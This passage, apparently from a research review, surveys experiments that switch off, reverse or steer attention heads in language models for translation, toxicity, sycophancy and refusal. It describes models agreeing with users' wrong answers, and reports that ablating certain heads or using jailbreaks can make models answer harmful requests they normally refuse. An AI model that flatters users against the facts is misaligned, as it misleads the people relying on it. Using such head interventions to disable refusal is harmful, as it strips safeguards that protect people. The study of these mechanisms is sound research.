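On translation, the mask does about as well as the instruction. The gap on antonyms probably exaggerates the mask's advantage. An answer counts only if the one expected antonym appears within the first ten tokens, so a model that starts with a full sentence or picks a different valid antonym gets no credit. Training the mask on 2,298 examples fits it to the kind of answer in the dataset, while the instruction doesn't specify what kind of answer is expected.

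Han et al. also report that switching off heads outside the chosen group can improve performance. The blog post reports a test of this in which the instruction was kept and the closed gates were gradually reopened. The model's average loss on the reference translations, which is lower when the model gives them higher probability, rose from 1.00 with the gates closed to 1.09 with them fully open. Some of the benefit of closing the gates may come from fitting the mask to the style of the training sentences. On a separate set of translated talks, with the closed gates left slightly open, adding the mask to the instruction raised BLEU from 0.312 to 0.330 for translation into Chinese and made almost no difference for translation into English.

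### What a "functional pathway" is

Han et al. use the term "functional pathway" for the interdependent group of heads that a task needs. The English-to-Chinese mask leaves about 820 heads on, more than the word "pathway" suggests, but that number doesn't measure the pathway's size. Every gate starts open, and the blog's training run had no penalty for leaving gates open, so a head may stay on only because it does no harm.

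Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AHAMask*, applied the method to three models that take a sound recording and answer in text, and their results show more clearly what the closed gates do. One model is SALMONN, built on a 13-billion-parameter language model with 1,600 heads. The other two are the base version of Qwen2Audio and its Instruct version, which was trained further to follow instructions. Each has 1,024 heads. The table gives accuracy in percent. The random masks leave the same number of heads on as the trained ones.

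| Model and task | No instruction | Instruction | Trained mask | Random mask | Heads left on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN, speaker's gender | 0.0 | 96.8 | 98.1 | 0.0 | 1,259 |
| SALMONN, speaker's emotion | 0.0 | 69.7 | 70.0 | 0.0 | 1,146 |
| Qwen2Audio-Instruct, speaker's emotion | 0.2 | 64.5 | 71.0 | 0.0 | 735 |
| Qwen2Audio-Base, same speaker or not | 0.0 | 49.2 | 85.8 | 0.0 | 797 |

The researchers then took one recording, of a woman crying "I know, I know", and turned on SALMONN's heads one by one in the order of their trained numbers. With up to 847 heads on, the output was empty or meaningless. With 848 to 872, the model named the wrong emotions. With 873 to 1,429, it correctly answered "Sad". With more heads on, it described the scene ("Someone is crying") and finally transcribed the words. This is only one recording, but it shows that the model needs enough heads on to work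 at all, and that the heads that would lead it to a different task have to be off. For some tasks, only a few heads have to be off. SALMONN transcribes speech without an instruction when just 75 of its 1,600 heads are off.

A mask also avoids errors caused by how an instruction is worded, since it has no wording. Writing SALMONN's transcription instruction in capital letters raised its word error rate from about 2% to 12%. The advantage of a mask over an instruction was greatest on combined tasks. When instructed to give a transcript, then a vertical bar, then the speaker's gender, SALMONN followed that format 16% of the time, compared with 98% when it used a mask trained on such outputs.

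However, masks don't carry over between models. Qwen2Audio-Instruct identified the speaker's gender correctly in 94% of recordings with its own mask and in none with the base model's mask, even though the two models have the same architecture. A developer who updates a model would probably have to retrain its masks. Each mask is static, but switching to the right one when the task changes is an adaptive step, which a person does here.

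### Switching off instructions or examples

A mask can also make a model ignore an instruction. A prompt can ask for antonyms by stating the task or by listing pairs such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short". Inferring the task from such examples is called in-context learning. Nam and colleagues could suppress instruction following in Llama 3 models without disrupting in-context learning, and vice versa, using the contrastive, two-dataset version of Causal Head Gating.

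The model must still encode the antonyms, since it can produce them when the prompt specifies the task in the other way. The gates block one way for the prompt to set the task. Head labels in Causal Head Gating vary so much between fits that a single fit doesn't identify "the instruction heads" of a model. A mask that suppresses instruction following would also need testing on instructions the developer wants the model to keep following, such as a rule against giving out private information.

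### Suppressing a topic or a tone

To control topics, Basile and colleagues chose heads whose outputs matched a list of words and reversed the sign of those outputs, which sets the gate to −1. This goes further than masking, because the head then suppresses what it would normally promote.

In Mistral-7B, reversing eight heads, or 0.8% of the total, noticeably lowered scores on trivia questions whose answer is a country. Scores on other questions fell more slowly, and reversing random heads had no significant effect. Reversing heads chosen with the logit lens lowered both kinds of score equally, so those heads mattered for trivia in general.

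The toxicity test used two collections of prompts written or selected to provoke offensive replies. A separate classifier counted the toxic replies, given here as a fraction of the number without any intervention:

| Prompts | 8 heads reversed | 16 heads | 32 heads | 32 random heads (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1.13 |
| Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

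Reversing 32 chosen heads cut toxic replies by 34% and 51%. The count of toxic words not used to choose the heads also fell, by 28% and 44%, so the effect extends beyond the original word list.

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, cite the suppression of toxic output as evidence that understanding individual heads now makes targeted control possible. The random-head comparison supports the claim that the control is targeted, but neither toxicity measure shows whether the remaining text was still relevant and well written. A model that rambled harmlessly would also score well. The prompts in the RealToxicityPrompts test also included an instruction to complete each text but "don't say anything nice", so some of the improvement there could come from the model following that instruction less closely. This can't explain the larger fall in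 toxicity on the second collection, where the prompts had no such instruction.

Basile and colleagues tested image captioning with LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which combines Mistral-7B with an image encoder. They either reversed the output of 32 heads or multiplied it by five, and measured quality as similarity to captions written by people. All figures are fractions of the value without intervention.

| Topic | Reversed: topic words | Reversed: quality | Amplified: topic words | Amplified: quality |
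|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.14 | 0.80 | 2.44 | 0.89 |
| Feelings | 0.03 | 0.97 | 4.57 | 0.88 |
| Quantities | 0.09 | 0.81 | 1.61 | 0.90 |

Reversing 32 random heads left quality at 0.97 or higher and slightly increased the number of topic words. Part of the quality loss for colours and quantities is unavoidable, because the human captions mention them and the edited ones no longer do. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater", which is less detailed but still correct.

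Amplifying the quantity heads carries a different risk, because it makes number words more likely whether or not the numbers match the picture. It changed the caption "Two women walking dogs on leashes" to "Three people walking two dogs on leashes".

Heads chosen for one topic can also affect another. Reversing the heads chosen for recognising digits lowered LLaVA's accuracy on traffic signs, probably because many signs contain numbers.

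Social bias is a harder target than toxicity. A classifier can judge whether a single reply is toxic, but a bias such as assuming that nurses are women appears only when researchers compare the model's responses to matched prompts. Switching off heads that carry information about gender would narrow the difference between those responses, but it could also stop the model from working out who "she" is in a sentence about Anna and Tom. Even a mask that made the model worse at everything could narrow the difference, so a lower bias score means little unless researchers also test general ability and how the model handles ordinary pronouns.

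### Raising accuracy, and the cost elsewhere

Some heads make a model's answers worse on average, and removing them can raise accuracy. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), Katzy, Popescu and colleagues looked for such heads in StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and 720 to 1,920 heads. They treated each head's attention weights as a picture, with one row and one column per token, and trained an image model to compress these pictures. A classifier then used the compressed pictures to predict whether StarCoder2 would complete a piece of Java code correctly. It was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on what kind of code was missing, such as a variable name, a number or a closing bracket.

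Removing heads that the classifier had singled out raised next-token accuracy by up to 13.6%, but removing too many made it collapse. The method finds heads whose behaviour differs between right and wrong completions, so one would expect it to pick out some heads that cause errors and others that are needed for correct answers. Katzy and colleagues describe the removal as a dynamic change during generation, so the result is better evidence that harmful heads exist than that one permanent mask would be safe.

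A mask can greatly lower a model's score on one benchmark while barely changing its scores on others, so checking for side effects with a single benchmark can miss the damage. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing one head in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B lowered its score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU from 60.4% to 23.7%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on GSM8K's mathematics problems fell by only 1.3 points, and its score on a set of school science questions, which the paper doesn't group with the multiple-choice exams, rose by 0.4 points. The head may therefore matter more for the format of the exam than for knowledge.

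Side effects can also differ between languages. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tests masks on school mathematics problems in four languages. The masks switch off 50 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, either at random or chosen as retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Heads switched off | English | Chinese | German | Swahili |
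|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 | 62.4 | 59.2 | 48.0 |
| 50 random heads | 67.2 | 45.2 | 41.6 | 14.0 |
| 50 retrieval heads | 20.8 | 25.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The random mask lowers the score by 6 points in English and 34 in Swahili, so an English-only test would make switching off 5% of the heads look fairly harmless. The table also shows why the random-head control matters. Masking retrieval heads lowers the Swahili score by 44 points, but random heads account for 34 of those, compared with 6 of 52 in English.

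### Changing whether a model reports tampering

The introspection experiment of Zou and colleagues superficially resembles masking. A model has to report whether and where someone added a concept's vector to its activations. The experiment intervenes on 32 "gate" heads in each model, which make up 2.8% of the heads in Qwen3-4B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.2% in Gemma-3-12B. In a run without the added vector, replacing these heads' outputs with those from a run with it made the model report a position more often. The reverse replacement made the model answer "none" more often when the vector had been added.

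This intervention uses a constant list of heads for each direction, but it copies their outputs from a paired run on the same prompt, so it isn't a fixed mask and every new prompt needs a second run. In the first direction, the copied outputs also add a signal that the untampered run doesn't contain, which switching heads off could not do.

Zou and colleagues show how specific that signal is by combining the gate heads' outputs from a run with the vector at one position with the router heads' outputs from a run with it at another. When they copied both in, the model usually named the position from the router heads' run. In an experiment closer to masking, they removed a few of the main components of each gate head's output without copying anything in, and this also made the models report positions less often.

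### What removal can and cannot do

Removal can suppress a behaviour, and it can unblock one that other heads were holding back. A simple calculation shows the limit. Let $d_h$ be the number of points that head $h$ adds to the right answer minus the number it adds to the strongest wrong answer, and let $d_0$ be the same difference for everything else in the model. Counting direct contributions only, the right answer leads by

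$$D = d_0 + \sum_h g_h d_h$$

If some of the $d_h$ are negative, closing the gates on those heads raises $D$ and may let the right answer win, as closing the copy head did in the Canberra example. But if $d_0$ and every $d_h$ are zero or negative, no component raises $D$, so no choice of gates between 0 and 1 can make it positive. A negative gate or a steering vector could still make the right answer win, because both can add points that no component supplied.

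In a real model this limit is not strict, because masking a head changes the input to later layers, so the values of $d_h$ change with the mask. The small size of a mask is a second reason to doubt that masking adds much. A mask for 1,024 heads holds at most 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes, about as much as one sentence of plain text. The Chinese vocabulary and grammar needed for translation can't fit in 128 bytes, so Llama-3.1-8B must have had them already.

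The argument is weaker for tasks with only a few possible answers. Qwen2Audio-Base's original training included little or no speaker-comparison data, yet a mask raised its accuracy on that task from 49% to 86%. The model may already have distinguished voices internally, and the mask may have connected this to the words "Yes" and "No". But the mask was trained on labelled recordings, and with $2^{1024}$ combinations of heads to choose from, that training could have produced a simple rule for the task. On transcription and translation, which were part of the base model's original training, an instruction worked better than the mask.

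Steering can achieve similar results by adding vectors to heads. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied three families of open models across 20 translation directions. They found one small set of heads for producing the target language and another for preserving the meaning of the sentence. When they added vectors to 1% of the relevant heads, the models translated without an instruction about as well as instructed models. Removing the heads disrupted the part of translation they served. A mask produces a translation by silencing the heads that favour another reply, about 200 of them in the sunset example, while steering strengthens the translation heads and leaves the others on.

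## Can switching off heads stop a model agreeing with a user's mistakes?

A model that correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked directly may still answer "Sydney" if the user says they think it's Sydney. Researchers call agreeing with the user instead of giving the correct answer sycophancy. They have traced it to individual heads in more detail than most other behaviours, and switching off some of those heads reduces it. But the results depend heavily on which heads they choose and on how the user disagrees.

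### Separating the opinion from the answer

A head that contributes to a sycophantic answer might carry the user's opinion, or it might fetch whatever answer the model is about to give. Switching off the second kind would damage correct answers too. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, distinguished the two kinds using three versions of each multiple-choice science question. In their example, the correct answer is helium (choice D), and hydrogen is choice B.

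| Prompt | What changes | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | D (helium) |
| Deceptive | The user adds "I believe the answer is (B)" | B (hydrogen) |
| Label-swapped | No opinion, but the letters B and D trade places | B (helium) |

Both altered prompts change the model's answer from D to B, but only the deceptive prompt contains an opinion. A head that delivers the final answer should therefore matter in both prompts, and a head that carries the opinion only in the deceptive one.

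Chen and colleagues tested this with activation patching, copying internal values from the plain run into each of the other runs. Let $\Delta$ be the score of the plain run's answer minus the score of the altered run's answer. The effect of a patch is

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}}-\Delta_{\text{altered}}}$$

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the plain run's preference.

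The first experiment patched the whole residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (layers 0 to 31), patching the label-swapped run had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from there on. Patching the deceptive run began to have an effect around layer 12. So for several layers before the model retrieves an answer, the last position contains information about the user's opinion.

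Patching single heads gave similar results. In the later layers, a head's effect in one altered run strongly predicted its effect in the other (correlation 0.85), as expected if these heads retrieve answers in general. In the earlier layers the correlation was only 0.26, and some heads, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, had a large effect only in the deceptive run. Probes could recover the user's wrong answer from these heads' outputs, but not the correct answer.

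The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's choice, and later heads look up what it points to. Copying an opinion head's output into an unrelated trivia question raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as copying an answer-retrieval head's output did. The opinion heads also do more than copy a word, since eight of the top ten were the same when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" rather than naming it.

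### Patching the opinion heads and switching them off

Patching four opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cut sycophancy from 100% to 13.5%. The starting figure is 100% because Chen and colleagues tested only questions on which the model had switched to the user's wrong answer, and used the wrong answer that had the strongest effect. For 32.8% of all the questions that Llama reliably answered correctly, at least one of the three possible wrong opinions changed its answer. If patching did not change the answers to the other questions, that share would fall to roughly 4%.

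The opinion signal is spread over more heads in the other two models. The last two columns below come from a different test, which set the output of one head at a time to zero. They show, in percentage points, the largest accuracy gain on deceptive prompts and the largest accuracy loss on plain prompts from zeroing any single head. The two figures may come from different heads.

| Model | Heads patched | Sycophancy after patching | Largest gain, one head off | Largest loss, one head off |
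|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 13.5% | 44 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 18.6% | 16.0 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10 | 23.0% | 17.8 | 5.3 |

Patching ten more heads in Gemma brought sycophancy down to 13.1%.

Patching removes only the part of each head's output that the user's opinion changed, while zeroing a head with a fixed mask removes everything the head does. Chen and colleagues therefore ranked heads for removal by how well the model did on both plain and deceptive prompts without them. Switching off a small set of the top-ranked heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama, with little loss of accuracy on plain questions.

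This is good evidence that a fixed mask can make a model less likely to agree with a user's stated opinion when it is wrong, at least for factual questions in models of this size. The paper doesn't report removing random heads as a control or using separate questions to rank and test the heads. Both would make the evidence stronger.

### When switching off heads makes a model agree more

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found the opposite. Zeroing 13 of the 208 heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%. The model's accuracy at judging statements true or false barely changed, going from 69% to 70%.

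Pandey chose the heads differently. Each prompt had the form "I believe the answer to '…' is …. Am I correct?", with a wrong answer in one version and the right answer in the other. Each head's score was the size of the difference between its average outputs on the two versions:

$$w_{l,h} = \bigl\lVert \bar o^{\,l,h}_{\text{wrong}} - \bar o^{\,l,h}_{\text{right}} \bigr\rVert$$

A second ranking of the heads used true and false statements with no user opinion. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 heads were in the top 15 of both rankings, compared with about one expected by chance. Across twelve models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the two lists shared 40% to 87% of their heads. Pandey concludes that these heads carry a signal that a statement is wrong, and that a sycophantic model detects the user's error but agrees anyway.

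On that reading, the two results are compatible. Suppose the user's opinion pushes the model towards agreeing by $P$ points and its recognition of the error pushes it away by $E$ points, so that it agrees if $P > E$. With $P = 5$ and $E = 4$, the model agrees with the mistake, and switching off the heads that produce $P$ stops it from doing so. If $P$ is only 3, the model disagrees, but switching off the heads that produce $E$ makes it agree.

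The two selection methods would tend to find different heads. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion, and kept the heads whose restored outputs moved the model back to the right answer. This favours heads that contribute to $P$. Both of Pandey's prompts contain an opinion, so $P$ is about the same in each and mostly cancels out, while the error signal is present in only one. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than opinion.

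However, this doesn't explain all of Pandey's results. The next table shows how much the score for agreeing, minus the score for disagreeing, changes when the shared heads are switched off. Positive numbers mean more agreement. The control switches off randomly chosen heads with equally large output matrices.

| Model | Shared heads | Shared heads off | Control heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | +3.91 | +0.61 |
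| Mistral-7B | 24 | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23 | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 16 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 | +4.60 | +0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | −1.64 | −0.01 |

In Qwen3-8B, the same procedure lowered the sycophancy rate by 61 percentage points. The intact model agreed with every wrong opinion in the test, so the rate could not have risen, but that doesn't explain why it fell. If the shared heads carried only an error signal, removing them should never reduce agreement. Pandey suggests that the direction of the change depends on the balance already present in each model, but this mostly restates the result without explaining it.

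One possible explanation is that the score $w_{l,h}$ has no sign. It measures how much a head's output changes when the user is wrong, but not whether the change pushes the model towards objecting or agreeing. A list of 25 heads could include some that push each way, in proportions that differ between models. The side effects of zero ablation may also contribute.

Another of Pandey's results is just as hard to explain. With all of Gemma-2-2B's heads ablated, restoring only two of the shared heads brought sycophancy to 58%, compared with 32% for the intact model in that test. Removing the shared heads therefore raises agreement, but so does removing every head except two of them. However, a model with 206 of its 208 heads disabled is a poor guide to how the intact model works.

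Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 50% both before and after zeroing, which is what guessing would give on a balanced true-or-false test, so it can't show that the model's knowledge survived. The 69% and 70% for Gemma-2-2B are more informative, though a model's accuracy on true-or-false statements could differ from its accuracy on open questions.

Nobody has yet settled this by switching off both sets of heads in the same model on the same prompts. Until someone does, a developer can't assume that removing the "sycophancy heads" on a published list will reduce sycophancy. In the largest models, removal may barely change sycophancy in either direction. Replacing the outputs of 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages changed sycophancy by 3.5 points, which was indistinguishable from the effect of doing the same to random heads.

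Retraining seems able to reduce sycophancy without removing the shared heads. Llama-3.3-70B starts from the same weights as Llama-3.1-70B but has newer assistant training. In Pandey's test, its sycophancy rate was 3.5%, compared with 39% for the older version, yet the overlap between the two head rankings fell only from 57 of 72 heads to 51.

### "Are you sure?" involves other heads

Users often push back without proposing their own answer. Chen and colleagues compared two user replies to a correct answer: "I don't think that's right. I believe the answer is (B)." and "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In Llama, only four of the ten most important early heads were the same for both replies, and the correlation between the heads' effects in the two cases was 0.27. When the user stated an opinion, eight of the top ten heads were the same whether the opinion appeared in the original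 question or in a second message.

Several of the heads specific to "Are you sure?" encode the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. That makes sense, since the user hasn't named a wrong answer for the model to adopt. Mistral also used a largely separate set of heads for this kind of pushback. Gemma gave in on only 0.8% of questions, too few to analyse.

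A mask for stated opinions would therefore leave much of the other problem in place. Combining two masks might not work well either. Some heads that make the model more likely to give in to "Are you sure?" made it less likely to give in when the user named an answer, so switching them off to counter the first kind of pushback could make the second more effective.

### Retraining or steering the heads behind a retraction

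Research on how models respond to "Are you sure?" is older than the work on opinion heads. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that made Llama-2-13B Chat begin its reply with "Apologies" instead of "Yes, I'm sure". They then replaced the outputs of the top heads with averages, adding heads step by step. The share of replies containing an apology fell from almost 100% to 18%, and accuracy after the challenge rose from about 30% to 44%.

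They used this only to check that they had the right heads. Their remedy, pinpoint tuning, retrains the selected heads and freezes the rest of the model. In Llama-2-13B this meant retraining 64 heads, or 4% of the total. In the training conversations, the assistant stood by correct answers but revised wrong ones, a distinction that switching a head off cannot teach the model.

| Llama-2-13B Chat | Correct answers kept after a challenge | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
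|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.9% | 33.9% |
| Whole model retrained | 84.1% | 25.3% |
| 64 selected heads retrained | 86.7% | 35.5% |

Retraining the selected heads reduced sycophancy as much as retraining the whole model, without the drop in mathematics performance that whole-model retraining caused. But the choice of heads mattered less than this suggests, because retraining 64 random heads achieved about four fifths of the improvement, raising the share of correct answers the model kept to 74.1% on average.

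Pinpoint tuning also did little to stop the model agreeing with users' stated opinions. On survey questions about philosophy, politics and language research, the original model gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 83.5% of the time, and the pinpoint-tuned model did so 81.3% of the time. Retraining the whole model on the same data lowered the rate only slightly further, to 80.7%, so the training examples may be as much of a limit as the heads. Still, the small effect would be expected if the two kinds of pressure work through different heads.

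Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, used fixed steering instead. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions about common misconceptions, challenged each answer with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and trained a probe on every head to tell replies that abandoned a correct answer from replies that kept it. The best probes were on a small number of heads in the middle layers. To the output $h$ of each of these heads they added

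$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where $w$ is the probe's direction, $\sigma$ is a scale factor and $\alpha$ is the strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from giving in. The heads, direction and strength stayed the same for every question. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that the model abandoned.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
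| No intervention | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Heads steered in a random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Heads steered in the probe's direction | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Feed-forward blocks steered | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Residual stream steered | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Steering the heads worked better than every alternative in both models, though the gain in Gemma was modest. In Llama, steering in a random direction achieved about a third of the improvement, so some of the effect comes from simply disturbing the heads. The benefit was smaller on other question sets. On MMLU, steering lowered Llama's rate of agreeing with users' mistakes from 63.9% to 58.8%, while the system prompt alone lowered it to 58.3%.

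Genadi and colleagues also compared their directions with directions for truthfulness. About a third of the top 32 heads were the same, but the directions were slightly opposed on average, and steering towards truthfulness raised accuracy without stopping the model from backing down. This seems to conflict with the heavy overlap Pandey found. Pandey attributes the discrepancy to differences in prompt format. But Genadi and colleagues studied pushback without a proposed answer, while Pandey studied stated opinions, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that these two behaviours may involve different mechanisms.

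### The cost to useful corrections

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophancy is one case of what they call in-context updating, the generally useful ability to revise an answer in light of new information in the prompt. The ability is useful because a user, textbook or search result that contradicts the model is sometimes right. The model goes wrong when it gives an unsupported opinion too much weight.

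They tested this on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, by pruning 1,000 individual weights in each, about one in ten million, rather than whole heads. The weights came from both attention and feed-forward blocks. They applied the idea behind gradient times activation to single weights, estimating how much zeroing each one would raise the loss on a sycophantic reply. They then pruned weights with high estimates, after excluding those that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. None of the examples used to select the weights contained a claim from an expert, a reference work or a tool.

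On new questions, pruning cut the share of answers that changed under user pressure from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen. Pruning 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Most general abilities stayed close to their original level, including learning made-up category labels from examples in the prompt.

But the pruned models were also less influenced by reliable sources. The table shows how much a claim increases the log-odds of the answer it supports, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that answer.

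| Claim added to the question | Llama: original | Llama: pruned | Qwen: original | Qwen: pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User gives a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source gives a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| User gives the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source gives the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In the last two rows, the model's own answer was wrong, so accepting the claim would have improved it. In Llama, pruning reduced the harmful influence of a user's wrong answers by 35%, but it reduced the useful influence of a reliable source's right answers by 53%. The result was better in Qwen, where the reductions were 42% and 25%.

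When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples reproduced 70% to 85% of the weights, so the overlap between the two behaviours is substantial but far from complete. A more selective remedy may therefore be possible.

A head in a model like Llama-3.1-8B contains about a million weights of its own, and switching it off removes everything those weights do. If pruning a few weights chosen to spare other abilities still makes a model less likely to change its answer when it should, removing whole heads could easily do the same. Other methods have a similar problem. Shapira and colleagues found that system prompts against sycophancy, and in open models activation steering, reduced deference to both users and reliable sources, and the two reductions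 had a correlation of about 0.9. Any remedy that is always on affects how the model responds to an expert's correction as well as to a user's mistake. An intervention that ran only when a claim lacked support might avoid this, if there were a way to detect such claims.

Unmodified models differ in the same way. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a reliable source's suggestion 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. A low sycophancy score can therefore mean that a model judges suggestions well or that it rarely changes its answer.

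Chen and colleagues' accuracy test could not have revealed this drawback for opinion heads, because its plain prompts contain no claims from anyone. The heads may respond to more than a user's beliefs. In one variation, the prompt stated "The answer is (B)." without attributing it to the user, and early heads still carried the assertion. They did so even in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, before any training as an assistant, although the strongest heads had less than half the effect they had afterwards. To measure the drawback, researchers would have to switch off the opinion heads and test the model on questions it gets wrong until a user or a textbook corrects it.

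Genadi and colleagues' accuracy and sycophancy figures give a rough estimate of how often a model replaced a wrong first answer with a right one after being asked "Are you sure?". With steering, these corrections rose from about 11% to 18% of all questions in Gemma and fell from about 12% to 11% in Llama, so steering didn't make either model much less likely to correct its errors. But "Are you sure?" gives the model no new information. The harder test is whether a steered model would still accept the right answer from a user.

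## How much does refusal depend on a few heads?

Assistant training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. If refusal depended on a handful of heads, disabling them would disable refusal too. A developer who masked the same heads to reduce sycophancy could then disable refusal by accident. Experiments have produced conflicting results, largely because researchers choose and disable the heads in different ways.

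### Conflicting results from removing heads

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) reported in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* that disabling one head in Llama-2-7b-chat sharply raised the share of harmful requests the model answered, with little loss on general tasks. The effect was smaller in Vicuna-7B, which starts from the same base model. By contrast, Srivastava and Panda (2026) zeroed up to 20 heads they had flagged as safety-critical in three newer models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, and each model complied with at most one request it had previously refused.

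How the researchers scored the heads may explain much of this difference. Zhou and colleagues looked for heads whose removal changed how the model processed harmful requests, while Srivastava and Panda looked for heads that attend most to the system prompt. A head can attend strongly to the system prompt without contributing to refusal, and a model trained to refuse may not need the system prompt to do so. Srivastava and Panda also used only 50 prompts per model, so their test could have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

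Other teams score heads by the refusal direction, which is the average residual stream on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. A head scores highly if its output has a large component along this direction. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) used these scores to choose a small group of heads in Llama-3-8B. Interfering with these heads made the model answer most of the harmful requests it normally refuses, while interfering with random heads had little effect. Srivastava and Panda tested the same model, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement. But the interventions also differed, since Yin, Han and Li did more than remove the heads' output.

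Even within one model, which heads are identified as safety-critical depends on the method used to disable them. Zhou and colleagues disabled heads in Llama-2-7b-chat in two ways, and the ten most important heads under one method hardly overlapped with the top ten under the other.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) studies an internal direction common to refusals on safety grounds and refusals for lack of knowledge. In models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, removing the five heads most aligned with this direction weakened the internal signal more than removing random heads did. The top heads were close together in the Llama and Qwen models but more spread out in Gemma. The paper cautions that these heads don't give a complete causal account, and a weaker signal doesn't always mean fewer refusals.

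Prompt format is another possible cause of disagreement. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) compared open-ended and multiple-choice versions of questions from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B refused many of the open-ended questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. On the questions it usually refused in open-ended form, the cosine similarity between its activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12. In the multiple-choice versions, the similarity was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. A low refusal rate on a multiple-choice benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary requests.

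Epifantsev and colleagues then removed ten heads that promote the answer letters. The probability of a token that typically begins a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, while removing random heads from the same layers changed little. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B. The measure is crude because the token (for example, "I") can also begin other responses. Still, the result suggests some heads counteract refusal, so removing heads can strengthen refusal as well as weaken it.

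None of these studies tested the competing lists of heads with the same intervention, model and prompts. Srivastava and Panda leave mean ablation and activation patching to future work. Nearly all the detailed experiments used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how refusal works in much larger models.

### Refusal also depends on the feed-forward blocks

Safety training may change the attention heads less than the rest of the model. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from a safety-trained 7-billion-parameter model into a version without that training. They tested the modified models on 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model had refused and the other version had answered. Copying all the feed-forward weights produced 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights produced 8. Copying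 the feed-forward weights also caused more refusals of harmless prompts, 33 out of 100 compared with 2.

The pattern was similar in a second pair of models, based on Llama-3.1-8B. On three sets of 30 harmful prompts, the feed-forward weights produced 21, 4 and 17 refusals, while the attention weights produced 5, 0 and 0. Zhou and colleagues had earlier made the opposite swap, giving a safety-trained model the attention weights of its base model, and similarly found that it stayed nearly as safe as before.

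These results are compatible with a single head being important. A head might learn during the original training to carry the information that a request is harmful, and safety training might then teach the feed-forward blocks to respond with a refusal. Even if safety training had barely changed that head, removing it would break refusal. Zong and colleagues show where safety training made most of its changes, but not which components a refusal passes through.

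### Signs of harm that survive an attack

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. Yin, Han and Li compared harmful requests that the model refused with successful jailbreak versions of the same requests. The jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal in some heads but strengthened it in others. The model could therefore fail to refuse while its activations still showed that the request was harmful.

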